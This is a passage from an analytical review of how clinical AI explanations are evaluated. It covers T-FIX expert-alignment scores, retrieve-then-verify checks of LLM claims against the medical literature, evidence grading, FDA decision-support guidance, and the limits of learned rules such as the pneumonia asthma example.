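All criteria have equal weight, however strong the research behind them. The list for cardiac arrest includes changes in the ST segment, a part of the heart tracing, whose link to cardiac arrest is described as "rare but possible". It also includes a sudden fall in heart rate, described as a well-documented precursor. A claim that fully captures either one scores 1. Under GRADE, the two could receive quite different certainty ratings.

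Ten specialists, five of them in medicine, covered all seven tasks. The main specialist for sepsis was a lung physician at an American hospital. Clinical guidelines usually draw on a much broader group of experts. Michigan Medicine's *Surviving sepsis* describes new guidelines for adults from a diverse panel, with many members from the low- and middle-income countries where sepsis is most common. The panel worked for months and made no recommendation on some questions because the evidence was insufficient.

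Havaldar and colleagues expect specialists to disagree, so they designed the lists to let users add and remove criteria. A hospital could therefore score explanations against its own standard, but its scores would not be comparable with those of a hospital that used a different list. The researchers' instructions for adding a new task make the specialist's review optional. Without that review, a high "expert alignment" score would only mean that an explanation agrees with an LLM's interpretation of the literature.

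### How accurate the automatic scoring is

Six PhD students in machine learning, who also co-wrote the paper, checked GPT-5-mini's work on 35 explanations, five from each task. The specialists had taught them how to judge alignment, and two of them checked each explanation. The explanations contained 295 claims, of which 211 had reached the labelling stage.

| Stage | Accuracy, all tasks | Kappa, all tasks | Accuracy, sepsis |
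|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 94% | 0.72 | 90% |
| Filtering and grouping | 87% | 0.40 | 85% |
| Alignment labels | 92% | 0.41 | 89% |

These percentages include half marks. For example, an explanation with one or two missing or wrong claims counted as half right. The annotators also judged GPT-5-mini's output instead of first labelling the claims themselves, which makes agreement more likely.

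Sepsis had the lowest accuracy for alignment labels and the lowest kappa (0.35) of any task. Most verdicts were favourable, which lowers kappa, so the two annotators may have agreed more often than 0.35 suggests. The sample is also tiny, probably 54 claims. The paper lists twice that number for sepsis, but its counts for each task add up to exactly twice its totals, presumably because it counts each claim once per annotator.

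The specialists reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and agreed with most of the labels, but Havaldar and colleagues give no figure for this. The sepsis specialists objected when GPT-5-mini separately judged signs that belonged together, such as a fever and fast breathing. They also thought that real diagnosis is more flexible than fixed thresholds. In the cardiac task, specialists found two nearly identical claims about heart rhythm, which the first stage should have merged, and a case where an age of 30 counted as "advanced age".

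Changing the LLM that scores the explanations can change how models rank. On the gallbladder task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Pro came last of six models when GPT-5-mini was the scorer and first when Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B was. Havaldar and colleagues nevertheless call the rankings largely consistent. They didn't compare scorers for sepsis or cardiac arrest.

### Scores for sepsis and cardiac arrest

In January 2026, Havaldar and colleagues ran six models on these tasks. For sepsis, the models used data from a patient's first two hours in the emergency department to predict whether the patient was at high risk of sepsis within 12 hours. The set had 100 patients, half of them positive. For cardiac arrest, the models used an image of two minutes of heart tracing and basic details about the patient to make a prediction for the next five minutes.

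Each model explained its predictions under four prompts. The plain prompt asked for reasons in three to five sentences. The others told the model to think step by step, to question its own reasoning, or to break the problem into smaller questions. Across all models and prompts, the average score ranged from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis and from 0.22 to 0.68 for cardiac arrest. For recognising emotions in online comments, the range was 0.66 to 0.92. The more elaborate prompts rarely helped. On sepsis, five of the six models did best with the plain or the step-by-step prompt.

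The results with the plain prompt were:

| Model | Sepsis: alignment | Sepsis: accuracy | Cardiac arrest: alignment | Cardiac arrest: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.43 | 63% | 0.54 | 61% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 62% | 0.52 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 62% | 0.68 | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.36 | 65% | 0.53 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 | 60% | 0.32 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 59% | 0.34 | 39% |

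The low sepsis scores don't necessarily mean that the medical content was poor. In the validation sample, only 33 of the 54 sepsis claims reached the labelling stage, so even full marks for all 33 would have given an average of about 0.61. Vague wording also lowers scores. The claim that advanced age is a risk factor for sepsis was labelled only "partial" because it didn't include the threshold of 65. The specialists agreed with that label, but the missing threshold makes very little difference to a doctor reading the claim.

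Explanations of low risk may be at a disadvantage. All nine sepsis criteria describe danger signs, while a good argument that a patient is safe relies largely on normal findings. In the astronomy task, GPT-5-mini gave "none" to a claim that an object's brightness showed no regular cycle, on the grounds that it contradicted the criterion about regular cycles. But the lack of a cycle is a good reason to think that the object is an exploding star. If GPT-5-mini treated a normal lactate the same way, sound explanations for many of the 50 patients without sepsis would have scored badly.

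### Alignment and predictive accuracy

Havaldar and colleagues found little sign that models that reason like specialists predict better. They correlated alignment with accuracy for each task and prompt, and averaged the results over the six models. Most of the correlations were small or not statistically significant. In the table, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best-aligned explanations on cardiac arrest but was right only 45% of the time.

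With 100 explanations, their test had an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, but only a 52% chance for 0.20 and a 17% chance for 0.10, so it could easily have missed a weak correlation.

The result is not enough to support Havaldar and colleagues' conclusion that high-performing LLMs do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. T-FIX scores what a model writes, which may differ from how it reached its prediction. The models also performed poorly on these two tasks. On sepsis, where guessing would be right half the time, none exceeded 68% with any prompt.

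The way the outcomes are defined probably weakens the correlation too. In the "cardiac arrest" task, a patient counts as positive if at least three of four vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure) went outside set limits within two minutes, whether or not an arrest occurred. The specialists' criteria concern warning signs of an actual arrest, such as delayed electrical conduction in the heart, and a patient's oxygen and blood pressure can fall without these signs.

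The benchmark labels a patient as having sepsis only if the patient has evidence of infection, failing organs and a temperature of at least 38 °C. But the SIRS criterion also accepts a temperature below 36 °C, because some patients with sepsis have a low temperature instead of a fever. If a model correctly predicts sepsis in such a patient and its explanation cites the low temperature and fast heart rate, the explanation can get full marks for alignment, but the benchmark counts the prediction as wrong unless the patient also develops a fever.

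## Checking each claim against published research

T-FIX gives full marks to any claim that captures one of its criteria, however little research supports the criterion. An assessor can check how well research supports a claim by using a procedure called retrieve-then-verify. For each atomic claim, the assessor searches the research for relevant passages, then decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do not address it. When the sources differ in quality, the assessor also has to record how strong they are, because a case report and a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several studies) can support the same claim.

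An assessor checking the invented claim that a raised D-dimer "triples" a man's risk of thrombosis would mark the increase in risk "supported" and the tripling "not found". A verdict of "not found" depends on how far the assessor searched.

### A test on 97 clinical trials

In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure at the US National Library of Medicine to risk-of-bias assessments generated by an LLM. In such an assessment, a reviewer judges from a trial's report whether flaws in the trial could have distorted its result. Risk of bias is also the first of the five faults for which GRADE lowers certainty.

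The trials came from a 2023 review by Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews. It covered programmes in which community health workers and other primary-level staff try to prevent mental disorders. Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini and GPT-5) completed Cochrane's standard risk-of-bias form, RoB 2, for 97 trials and explained each answer. Pairs of human reviewers had already completed the same form.

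A program then cut each trial report into overlapping passages of 1,400 characters. For each answer, it picked the five passages whose words best matched the question, the answer and the explanation, with rare words counting for more. GPT-5 read these passages and returned one of four verdicts: supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope. It also had to quote the report and give a one-sentence reason, so a person could check the verdict.

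Liang and colleagues count "contradicted" and "not found" as hallucinations, and their stricter rate also includes "out of scope". On average, 64.3% of GPT-5's answers had support. Its hallucination rate was 34.8%, or 35.7% on the stricter count. The other two models did slightly worse.

The table shows GPT-5's results for each part of the form. Two-way agreement means that GPT-5 and the human reviewers agreed after the researchers merged the finer categories into two. The paper reports the gap between two-way agreement and support, so the support figures here are two-way agreement minus that gap.

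| Source of possible bias | Two-way agreement | Exact agreement | Supported by the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 98% | 64% | 81% |
| Departures from the planned treatment | 94% | 54% | 60% |
| Missing data | 81% | 71% | 57% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 80% | 42% | 67% |
| Choice of which results to report | 95% | 45% | 62% |
| Overall conclusion | 100% | 91% | 63% |

Two-way agreement was 90% to 98% according to the abstract, but only 78% to 83% across the three models for missing data and measurement of the outcome.

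The last row shows most clearly that a conclusion can be right but unsupported. GPT-5's overall conclusions all matched the human ones on the two-way measure, but 37% of them lacked support in the passages. An assessor who checked only whether the conclusions were right would have missed the lack of support.

The true share of unsupported answers is probably lower than a third. Liang and colleagues gave GPT-5 at most 7,000 characters (roughly 1,100 words) of a report for each answer. When they raised the number of passages from one to three to five, support rose each time for every type of outcome. They stopped at five, so some of the "hallucinations" may have had support elsewhere in the report. Searching by shared words also misses paraphrases, because a claim that staff could not foresee the next patient's treatment may share few words with a passage about sealed opaque envelopes.

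Some correct answers may also be impossible to support with a quotation. If a report never mentions how the researchers handled missing data, "no information" is the right answer on the form, but there is no passage to quote. To judge whether researchers reported only their favourable results, a reviewer often needs the trial's original plan, which is usually a separate document.

The verdicts also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-3.5 marked far more answers as "out of scope". GPT-5 judged its own answers as well as the other models', and the paper doesn't report how often human reviewers would have agreed with GPT-5's verdicts.

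When GPT-5 wrote its assessments with minimal reasoning, support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and two-way agreement from 89.5% to 77.7%, so the results depend on the model that writes the explanation as well as on the search. A separate test used a small language model to measure how close each explanation was in meaning to the passages. The median similarity was 0.49 for supported answers and 0.46 for the rest, too small a difference for a similarity score to replace a judge that reads the passage.

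Explanations of clinical risk are harder to check than these assessments. Liang and colleagues always knew which document to search, but the support for a claim about a risk factor could be in any of thousands of papers, and those papers may disagree.

### Comparing a model's reasons with a curator's

Even when given the right paper, an LLM may accept it as support too easily. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) tested eight models on records from ClinGen, a US-funded project in which experts read papers to decide whether genes and genetic variants cause disease. In one task, the model received a paper, a variant and a written criterion, and had to decide whether the paper met the criterion.

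The curators answered "met" in 43% of the 242 cases, but GPT-4o, the best model, did so in 66%. It recognised 80% of the papers that met the criterion and only 44% of those that did not. Its F1 score, which combines the share of "met" cases it found with the share of its "met" answers that were right, was 0.634, while answering "met" every time would have scored about 0.61. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be stricter, but anyone who uses an LLM for the verification step should test it on claims that the source doesn't support.

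ClinGen's curators also write down their reasons, so Queen and colleagues could compare reasons as well as answers. For papers that a model had classified correctly, they asked an LLM judge whether the model's explanation and the curator's referred to the same evidence and drew the same conclusion from it.

| Model | Reasons match, no examples in the prompt | Reasons match, 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
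| GPT-4o | 49% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 66% | 68% |
| Llama 4 | 53% | 56% |

Without examples, GPT-4o gave a different reason from the curator's about half the time, even though its classification was right. Examples helped it most, but it may have learned the curators' writing style from them as well as their reasoning. Queen and colleagues suggest that the judge is more likely to decide that two reasons match when they are written in a similar style.

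They also warn that the comparison measures correspondence with human interpretation and not absolute "correctness", because a model can read a paper differently from the curator and still be right. The judge they chose couldn't recognise such cases because they gave it the question and the two explanations but not the paper. Including the paper slightly lowered its agreement with a manual review, from an F1 of 0.744 to 0.723. In the abstract, they conclude that models "often hallucinate or misinterpret results", but a mismatch with the curator isn't enough to establish this.

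The benchmark also covers strength of evidence. ClinGen gives each type of experiment a default score, which curators raise or lower according to how convincing the experiment is. The best model, o4-mini, chose the same direction as the curators (up, down or unchanged) 45% of the time, compared with 16% for random scores.

### What "strong evidence" means when a model writes it

Explanations of risk often include a judgment of the evidence, such as "strong evidence" or "established risk factor". Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether LLMs can grade evidence when asked, and whether their internal representations contain information about its strength that is missing from their answers.

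The study tested 22 open-weight models, which researchers can download and inspect, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each model processed short clinical claims graded high, moderate, low or very low. The study asked each model for one of these four grades, and also predicted the grade from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. For these predictions, Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple classifier on the activations at the end of each of 14,425 claims. The study then compared the two methods on 3,093 other claims.

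| Median across models | Classifier on activations | Stated grade, no examples | Stated grade, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grade | 47% | 22% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with the true grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the claims were in perfect order of strength, and 0 would mean that the order was unrelated to strength. The correlation for the stated grades was close to 0. When given no examples, six of the 22 models produced no usable grades because they either chose the same grade almost every time or ignored the format.

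The 47% accuracy is slightly below the 49% that would come from answering "low" for every test claim. The correlation of 0.34 is better evidence that the activations contain some information about the grade.

Most of that information seems to be in the wording of the claims. A classifier that used only counts of words and word fragments, without any LLM, separated the grades better than the activations did. It scored 78.9, against a median of 71.8 for the activations, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Adding the activations to the word counts didn't improve the result for any model. When the classifier was trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, its score fell to 52. The models therefore don't seem to contain a general measure of evidence strength that is missing from their answers.

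The grades also limit what the study shows about stated grades. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports. Their grades depended on how each trial's automatic risk-of-bias score ranked within that database, with the top band graded moderate, the middle low and the bottom very low. Each claim was the trial's main finding, which usually gives little idea of how well the researchers ran the trial, so a doctor who saw only the claim would probably struggle to guess the band too. The models might do better on well-known risk factors. The study also didn't test closed models such as Claude or GPT-5.

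Tayebi Arasteh recommends an external check that flags weakly supported claims from the activations or the text. In the test, the flag was right for a median of 70.6% of claims, but 73% of the claims were weakly supported, so flagging every claim would have been right slightly more often. The flag ranks claims better than chance, which could help an assessor decide which to look up first.

Assessors need to check "strong evidence" as a separate atomic claim. For example, "there is strong evidence that chemotherapy causes catheter clots" needs one verdict on whether chemotherapy causes the clots and another on whether the evidence is strong.

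### Four claims about one patient's thrombosis risk

The explanation of the 74-year-old man's risk, which scored 7 for EBM, includes four claims that an assessor can look up. The verdicts below are based on a few observational studies and reviews, not on clinical guidelines or a systematic search, so a wider search could change them.

The man's granulocyte-to-lymphocyte ratio is 1.82, just above the threshold of 1.8 that the explanation attributes to "some studies". The explanation doesn't name the studies, so failing to find them can't prove the claim wrong. The closest match is *Development and validation of a competing risk nomogram*, which covers patients with gastrointestinal cancer and a PICC. It uses the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, which is similar because most granulocytes are neutrophils. The best cut-off was 3.04, which correctly identified 68% of the patients who developed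 a clot and 65% of those who did not.

The man's neutrophil ratio can't be higher than his granulocyte ratio, so he would be in the lower-risk group by this study's cut-off. But his cancer is in the lung, where the best cut-off may differ. The verdict on the threshold of 1.8 is "not found".

**The PICC.** All the patients in this dataset had a catheter, so the useful comparison is between a PICC and other catheters. *Prevention of Peripherally Inserted Central Catheter (PICC)-Associated Vein Thrombosis in Cancer* describes a meta-analysis of 5,636 cancer patients in which clots were more common with PICCs than with ports, which surgeons place under the skin. The odds of a clot with a port were 0.43 times those with a PICC (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.80), so the odds with a PICC were about 2.3 times those with a port.

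The claim is rated "supported", but according to the review, most studies of clots in cancer patients with PICCs were small, looked back at old records and defined the outcome differently. Under GRADE, these are reasons to consider lowering certainty. *High risk of deep vein thrombosis associated with peripherally inserted central catheters* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports arm clots in 249 of 8,028 cancer patients with a PICC, or 3.1%. That figure helps estimate the man's risk, but it can't support the claim by itself because every patient in the study had a PICC.

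According to the explanation, a normal D-dimer result may not reliably exclude a clot, "especially in cancer patients where baseline levels can vary". Bosch and colleagues describe two studies of suspected arm clots. In the larger one, the test missed 8% of clots, which supports the first part of the claim. The support is indirect because that study wasn't limited to cancer patients.

The reason about baseline levels is weaker. Cancer's effect on D-dimer explains false alarms, but not why a patient with a clot would have a normal level. A verifier that gave the whole sentence one verdict would probably miss this gap, because the conclusion is reasonable.

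**Age.** The explanation calls advanced age an independent risk factor for vein clots in general, and uses this to argue that the man is at risk of a catheter clot. "Independent" means that the link remains after researchers adjust for other factors. *Risk factors for peripherally inserted central catheter-related venous thrombosis in adult patients* adjusted for other factors in cancer patients at three hospitals in Hunan, China, and found that patients over 65 had 1.79 times the odds of a PICC clot (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.39). Everyone in the study had had an ultrasound scan, so they may not represent PICC patients in general.

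The study of gastrointestinal cancers found no significant link with age, but it didn't adjust for other factors, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a link. The claim is rated "supported" for catheter clots, with a note that studies conflict. These two studies don't address the broader claim about all vein clots.

| Claim | Verdict | Strength of the sources |
|---|---|---|
| A granulocyte-to-lymphocyte ratio above 1.8 raises risk | Not found | One study of a related ratio, with a higher cut-off |
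| A PICC raises risk | Supported, compared with a port | Meta-analysis, in a field of mostly small retrospective studies |
| A normal D-dimer doesn't exclude a clot in cancer | Supported indirectly; the reason given is not | One study, not specific to cancer |
| Age is an independent risk factor | Supported for PICC clots | One adjusted cohort; other studies conflict |

Liang and colleagues use four verdicts, none of which covers conflicting studies or a sound conclusion with a poor reason. An assessor who recorded only a one-word verdict for each claim would lose most of what they found in the search, so the notes on strength matter as much as the verdicts.

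A search can also supply information that an explanation leaves out, such as how the man's normal platelet count affects his risk. *Biomarkers Associated with Thrombosis in Patients with Peripherally Inserted Central Catheter* pooled 14 studies and found that patients with a PICC clot had on average 8.76 × 10⁹/L more platelets than those without. This difference is real but small compared with the normal range of roughly 150 to 400 × 10⁹/L, so it is of little use in judging one patient's risk.

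### What the FDA asks software to show

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals falls outside the definition of a medical device. The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 6 January. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets four criteria in the law.

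The fourth criterion concerns explanations. The software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state:

- the intended use
- the patient population
- the required inputs
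- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language

An article in the National Law Review adds that the software should show relevant information about the patient and other "knowns" and "unknowns".

Most of Frier Levitt's list describes the software as a whole. A developer could provide everything on it and still show doctors an explanation that attributes a threshold to "some studies". Doctors would have more to review if they also had a record of the passages found for each claim, with a verdict and a note on strength.

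Software that fails any of the other criteria is a device, however good its explanations are. This includes software that analyses a heart tracing, as the models in the T-FIX cardiac task did. Another article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it applies the fourth criterion, so sepsis prediction in an emergency department could have difficulty meeting it. The automated check by Liang and colleagues took between 50 and 158 seconds per trial, but a doctor treating a patient with suspected sepsis may not have time to read the results.

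## When patient data and accepted medical knowledge disagree

Published research can show whether a claim about risk holds in general, but an assessor needs a hospital's own records to tell whether it holds for that hospital's patients. The two sources sometimes conflict. For example, a D-dimer of 0.84 mg/L is above the usual limit but may be ordinary for a cancer patient without a clot. Shao and colleagues count agreement with both sources as EBM, but their rubric covers only medical knowledge, so raters have no instructions for a claim that fits one source and contradicts the other.

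### How RCA learns its rules

In RCA, one LLM uses the current rules to predict the outcome for each training patient. Another receives up to 25 wrong predictions at a time, with the true outcomes, and rewrites the rules to correct the errors. After each pass through the training data, a checking LLM deletes rules that are wrong or too specific. The thrombosis system makes 15 passes.

The published example of the statistical summary is for diabetes. It gives the mean and five percentiles of each numerical variable, separately for patients with and without the disease. A group's 75th percentile is the value that three quarters of its patients fall below.

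The prompts require rules to be supported by medical knowledge, but the LLMs don't search the literature. They receive the patient statistics in the prompt, but the medical knowledge has to come from their training.

Shao and colleagues illustrate the process with a chemotherapy patient who had a PICC, a D-dimer of 0.58 mg/L, and a granulocyte-to-lymphocyte ratio of 0.94.

1. An existing rule predicts a high risk for anyone with chemotherapy, a central catheter and a D-dimer above 0.50, so the LLM predicts a clot. The patient had none.
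2. The LLM proposes an exception for patients with a ratio of 0.9 to 1.0 and a D-dimer of 0.4 to 0.6, which fits this patient and few others.
3. The checking LLM consults the summary. Among patients without a clot, the 75th percentile for D-dimer is 1.12, and the ratio typically lies between 0.86 and 2.63.
4. The new rule is that patients with a ratio in that range and a D-dimer below 1.12 are less likely to develop a clot, even during chemotherapy.

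In their comments on the example, Shao and colleagues go further than the rule and call anything under 1.12 "safe for this group".

### What the 75th percentile leaves out

The figure of 1.12 describes only patients without a clot. It is their 75th percentile, so about 75% of them fall below it by definition. The same would be true of the 75th percentile of any variable, including one unrelated to clots, such as house number.

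To find out whether a low D-dimer reduces the risk, an assessor also needs the share of patients with a clot who fall below 1.12. Shao and colleagues don't give this share, so suppose it is 40%. The likelihood ratio is the share of clot patients with the result divided by the share of other patients with it:

Likelihood ratio = 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53

Of the dataset's 315 patients, 32 had a clot, which is a risk of about 10%, or odds of 32 to 283. Multiplying those odds by 0.53 lowers the risk to about 6%. About 13 of the 32 patients with a clot and 212 of the 283 without one would have a D-dimer below 1.12, so a doctor who took "safe" literally would miss those 13 clots.

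The result depends entirely on the assumed 40%. The 75th percentile is 1.12 in every row of this table:

| Share of clot patients below 1.12 mg/L | Likelihood ratio | Risk of a clot below 1.12 mg/L |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.53 | 5.7% |
| 75% | 1.00 | 10.2% |
| 90% | 1.20 | 11.9% |

The diabetes summary covers people with and without diabetes, so the two groups can be compared. Among people without diabetes, the 75th percentile is 124 mg/dL for glucose and 78 mmHg for diastolic blood pressure. Interpolation between the published percentiles puts about 29% of people with diabetes below 124 mg/dL and about 62% below 78 mmHg. The likelihood ratios are roughly 0.38 and 0.83, so glucose below 124 mg/dL is good evidence against diabetes, but diastolic pressure below 78 mmHg is very weak evidence against it.

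If the thrombosis summary has the same format, the checking LLM could have made this comparison, though with few patients. The training set was three fifths of the dataset, or 189 patients, probably including about 19 with clots. If eight of those 19 had a D-dimer below 1.12, the 95% confidence interval would be about 20% to 67% for the share and about 3% to 9% for the risk.

The summary also describes one variable at a time, so it can't show how often patients with a low D-dimer, an ordinary ratio and chemotherapy had a clot. The LLM that rewrites the rules receives only errors, so it gets no data on the patients whose clots the old 0.50 rule correctly predicted. If the new rule misses such clots, they become errors in a later pass, and the system can then correct itself. One sample patient in Shao and colleagues' own prompt, a 30-year-old woman, had a clot and a D-dimer of 0.1, which is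 a reason not to treat low values as safe.

### Whether 0.84 mg/L is high

Shao and colleagues use another patient to argue for learning thresholds from the data. This patient had a central venous catheter, was receiving chemotherapy and had a D-dimer of 0.84 mg/L. The LLM DeepSeek-R1 treated the D-dimer as a sign of high risk and predicted a clot. RCA described the level as well below the risk threshold and correctly predicted no clot. They argue that DeepSeek-R1 misinterpreted the result because it relied on general knowledge.

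A D-dimer of 0.84 is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so a rater who applies the EBM rubric should accept the claim that it is raised. The claim that this value makes a clot likely has much weaker support, because cancer often raises D-dimer without a clot. The patient's outcome adds little evidence, since about nine in ten patients in the dataset had no clot.

DeepSeek-R1 received the same statistical summary as RCA, so it had the local figures but not RCA's rules. Those rules don't give one clear threshold either. The paper mentions a learned threshold of 1.5, while the worked example uses 1.12. The final rules divide patients at 1.0 and 2.0. To predict a clot, they require three or more other moderate risk factors if the patient's value is below 1.0, two if it is between 1.0 and 1.99, and one if it is 2.0 or higher.

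For a different patient, RCA's explanation describes a D-dimer of 0.89 as "moderately elevated". Someone reading both explanations would see 0.84 described as low and 0.89 as raised. Both descriptions can be right if the first uses a local threshold and the second uses the laboratory limit, but the reader needs to know which standard applies to each.

Published research gives some support to a higher threshold. In the cohort of 23,505 patients, the best cut-offs for predicting later clots were all above 0.5, the limit doctors use to rule out an existing clot. The data and the literature therefore appear to conflict partly because predicting a later clot and ruling out an existing one are different tasks.

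A marking scale could mark agreement with published research separately from agreement with a named set of patient records. "Above the laboratory limit of 0.5 mg/L" would need a published reference, while "low for patients at this hospital" would need counts from patients with and without clots. The explanation should also include the number of patients, because a threshold based on 19 clots is much less reliable than one based on thousands.

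Better evidence supports Shao and colleagues' broader complaint that LLMs miss local patterns. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) compared XGBoost with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small LLM, at predicting kidney injury in 300 hospital patients. Where XGBoost was most confident, it was right 99% of the time, while the LLM, with four examples in its prompt, was right 65% of the time. Where XGBoost was moderately confident, each was right about 73% of the time.

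Dasula and colleagues infer that the first group of cases depends on patterns specific to the data, while general medical knowledge is enough for the second. The remaining 35 patients fit this explanation less well. XGBoost was least confident about them, but it still beat the LLM by 74% to 54%.

### Asthma and death from pneumonia

Local data can also support a dangerous rule. In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested ways to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

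The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the general population's. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

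Doctors could see the fault in the rule because they knew about asthma, but a comparison with the training data would have missed it. RCA's statistical summary, for example, would have shown fewer deaths among patients with asthma, in agreement with the rule. But RCA's prompts also require medical support, so the LLM would probably have rejected the rule.

Treatment could distort the thrombosis rules in the same way. None of the 17 variables in Shao and colleagues' dataset records whether a patient took a blood thinner. If doctors gave blood thinners more often to patients with a high D-dimer, the drugs would prevent some of those patients' clots, and a high D-dimer would look less dangerous than it is.

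Neural networks were the most accurate models in the pneumonia project, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma effect, but they worried because they couldn't see what other similar patterns the networks had learned.

Later work justified this concern. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model on data from the project, covering 14,199 patients. The model consists mainly of a separate curve for each variable, which an expert can inspect, delete or redraw. It again linked asthma to a lower risk of death, and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers in the 1990s hadn't noticed the problem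 with chest pain because their rule-learning method had produced no rule about it.

Deleting the asthma effect is easier than choosing the right value to replace it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) sets the effect to zero and calls this a conservative edit, because asthma may raise the risk. The existing data can't show by how much, and Caruana notes that collecting the right data would be unethical. Researchers would have to withhold intensive treatment from patients who need it.

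### Comparing a model's main factors with clinical knowledge

Many clinical models don't have curves that an expert can read, so researchers compare their feature attributions with clinical knowledge instead. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison using records of adult ward patients at a hospital in Brisbane, Australia. The models predicted whether a patient would trigger a deterioration alert in the next eight hours. The hospital's system recorded which measurement, such as blood pressure or oxygen saturation, set off each alert. For every correct prediction, the researchers checked whether the factor with the largest attribution matched that measurement.

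| Model and attribution method | Top factor matches the trigger | Top factor is administrative, such as length of stay | Match without the administrative cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 48% | 37% | About 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | About 79% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% | About 75% |

The last column follows from the other two and agrees with the published range of 75% to 80%. Deep Taylor decomposition divides a neural network's output among its inputs.

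Brankovic and colleagues call the higher figures clinically relevant, but the cases they left out are especially useful for checking the model. If SHAP is right, XGBoost relied mainly on administrative factors in more than a third of its correct predictions, so the mismatch comes from the model rather than from an error in the attribution. Excluding these cases makes the explanations look more medical but doesn't change how the model works.

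The study also lacks a baseline. If low oxygen saturation set off most of the alerts, a method that always named it would score well. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) includes a baseline in its test on short written triage cases. The cases contained sentences with real warning signs, and some also had alarming but misleading details. Depending on the attribution method, 48% to 56% of the words ranked most influential were in the warning-sign sentences, compared with about 33% for a random ranking.

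Experts' lists of important factors are a less certain standard than recorded triggers. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, studied readmissions to a children's hospital. Only one of the top five factors in a logistic regression, the type of model clinicians accept most readily, was among those senior health administrators had suggested. Such mismatches arise partly because related measurements change together. A model may use breathing rate where a doctor would look at oxygen saturation, although both reflect the same decline.

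### Unexpected patterns that are true

Making a model conform to clinical knowledge doesn't always reduce its accuracy. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 patients treated for prostate cancer. After surveying five clinicians, they chose nine variables, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never improve predicted survival. In an ordinary XGBoost model, predicted survival instead rose and fell irregularly as tumour stage increased. A version that had to meet the requirement was just as accurate. Both ranked a patient who survived above one who died about 77% of the time.

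The irregular patterns therefore did not measurably improve accuracy, and accuracy figures alone would not have revealed them. However, this study used the judgment of a few clinicians as its standard, and some patterns that clinicians don't expect are real.

Caruana and colleagues give an example from a second dataset, on hospital readmission within 30 days. A few recent outpatient visits increased the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year reduced it. Many of the patients with that many visits were on dialysis and received regular care at the hospital once or twice a week. A developer who required the risk to rise with every visit would have removed a useful finding, and a rater who expected the same would mark down a correct explanation.

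Other patterns reflect what doctors do more than how a disease works. In the pneumonia data, patients without a blood urea test had a lower risk, apparently because doctors don't usually order the test for people who seem healthy. The explanation "low risk because nobody measured urea" would accurately describe the model's reasoning but would probably score poorly on medical content.

An LLM can make such an account sound more medical. *NEURON* (2026) compares SHAP output with prose that an LLM wrote from SHAP values. Both described the same model, but the prose scored 0.79 for clinical sense-making and the SHAP output scored 0.27. The prose covered factors that made up 94% of the total SHAP weight, so the LLM did not get the higher score by leaving out most of what the model relied on. But the LLM supplied the added medical sense, and it could write an equally sensible paragraph about a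 model with a fault like the asthma rule.

SHAP values for one patient may not reveal such a fault either. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns against using SHAP to show the general relationship between a variable and risk. Vallon and colleagues instead set the tumour stage to each possible value for all test patients and averaged the predictions, which made the irregular pattern visible. They also showed six clinicians SHAP charts from the two versions of the model, for 216 patients in total, and asked which version made the better prediction. The difference was clearer to the clinicians when the two versions' SHAP values for a patient differed more, so a clinician who sees only a few similar charts could easily miss the fault.

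## How clinicians rate explanations and how far they agree

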